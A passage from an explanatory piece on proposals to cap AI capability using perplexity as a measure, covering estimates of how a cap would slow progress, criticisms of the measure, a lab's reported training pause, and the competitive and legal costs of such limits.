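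In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly notes that OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much a limit might slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a limit. It would probably take less, because the companies would put more effort into kinds of training the limit didn't cover.

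Anthropic's criticism of the measure is well supported, but it isn't a reason to reject limits altogether. Pachocki proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements, and both companies say they want shared standards. Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which would make cheating harder. OpenAI's two essays don't propose any outside check.

Constantin (2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*) points out that OpenAI's proposal also leaves out where the first limit should be and what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI published figures that help its competitors and says it paused training its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", so the education researcher Stephen Downes is too dismissive when he calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes, 2026, *People must remain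 in control of the future*). But one company's pause doesn't bind the others, and an agreement between competitors to hold back products could break competition law unless a government approved it.

A limit would also shrink the leaders' advantage in capability, which is much of what customers pay them for. If the leaders stopped at a limit for a year, developers that charge less could catch up and drive prices down, while the leaders still owed their suppliers for compute. The cost to the leaders would grow as long as the limit lasted.
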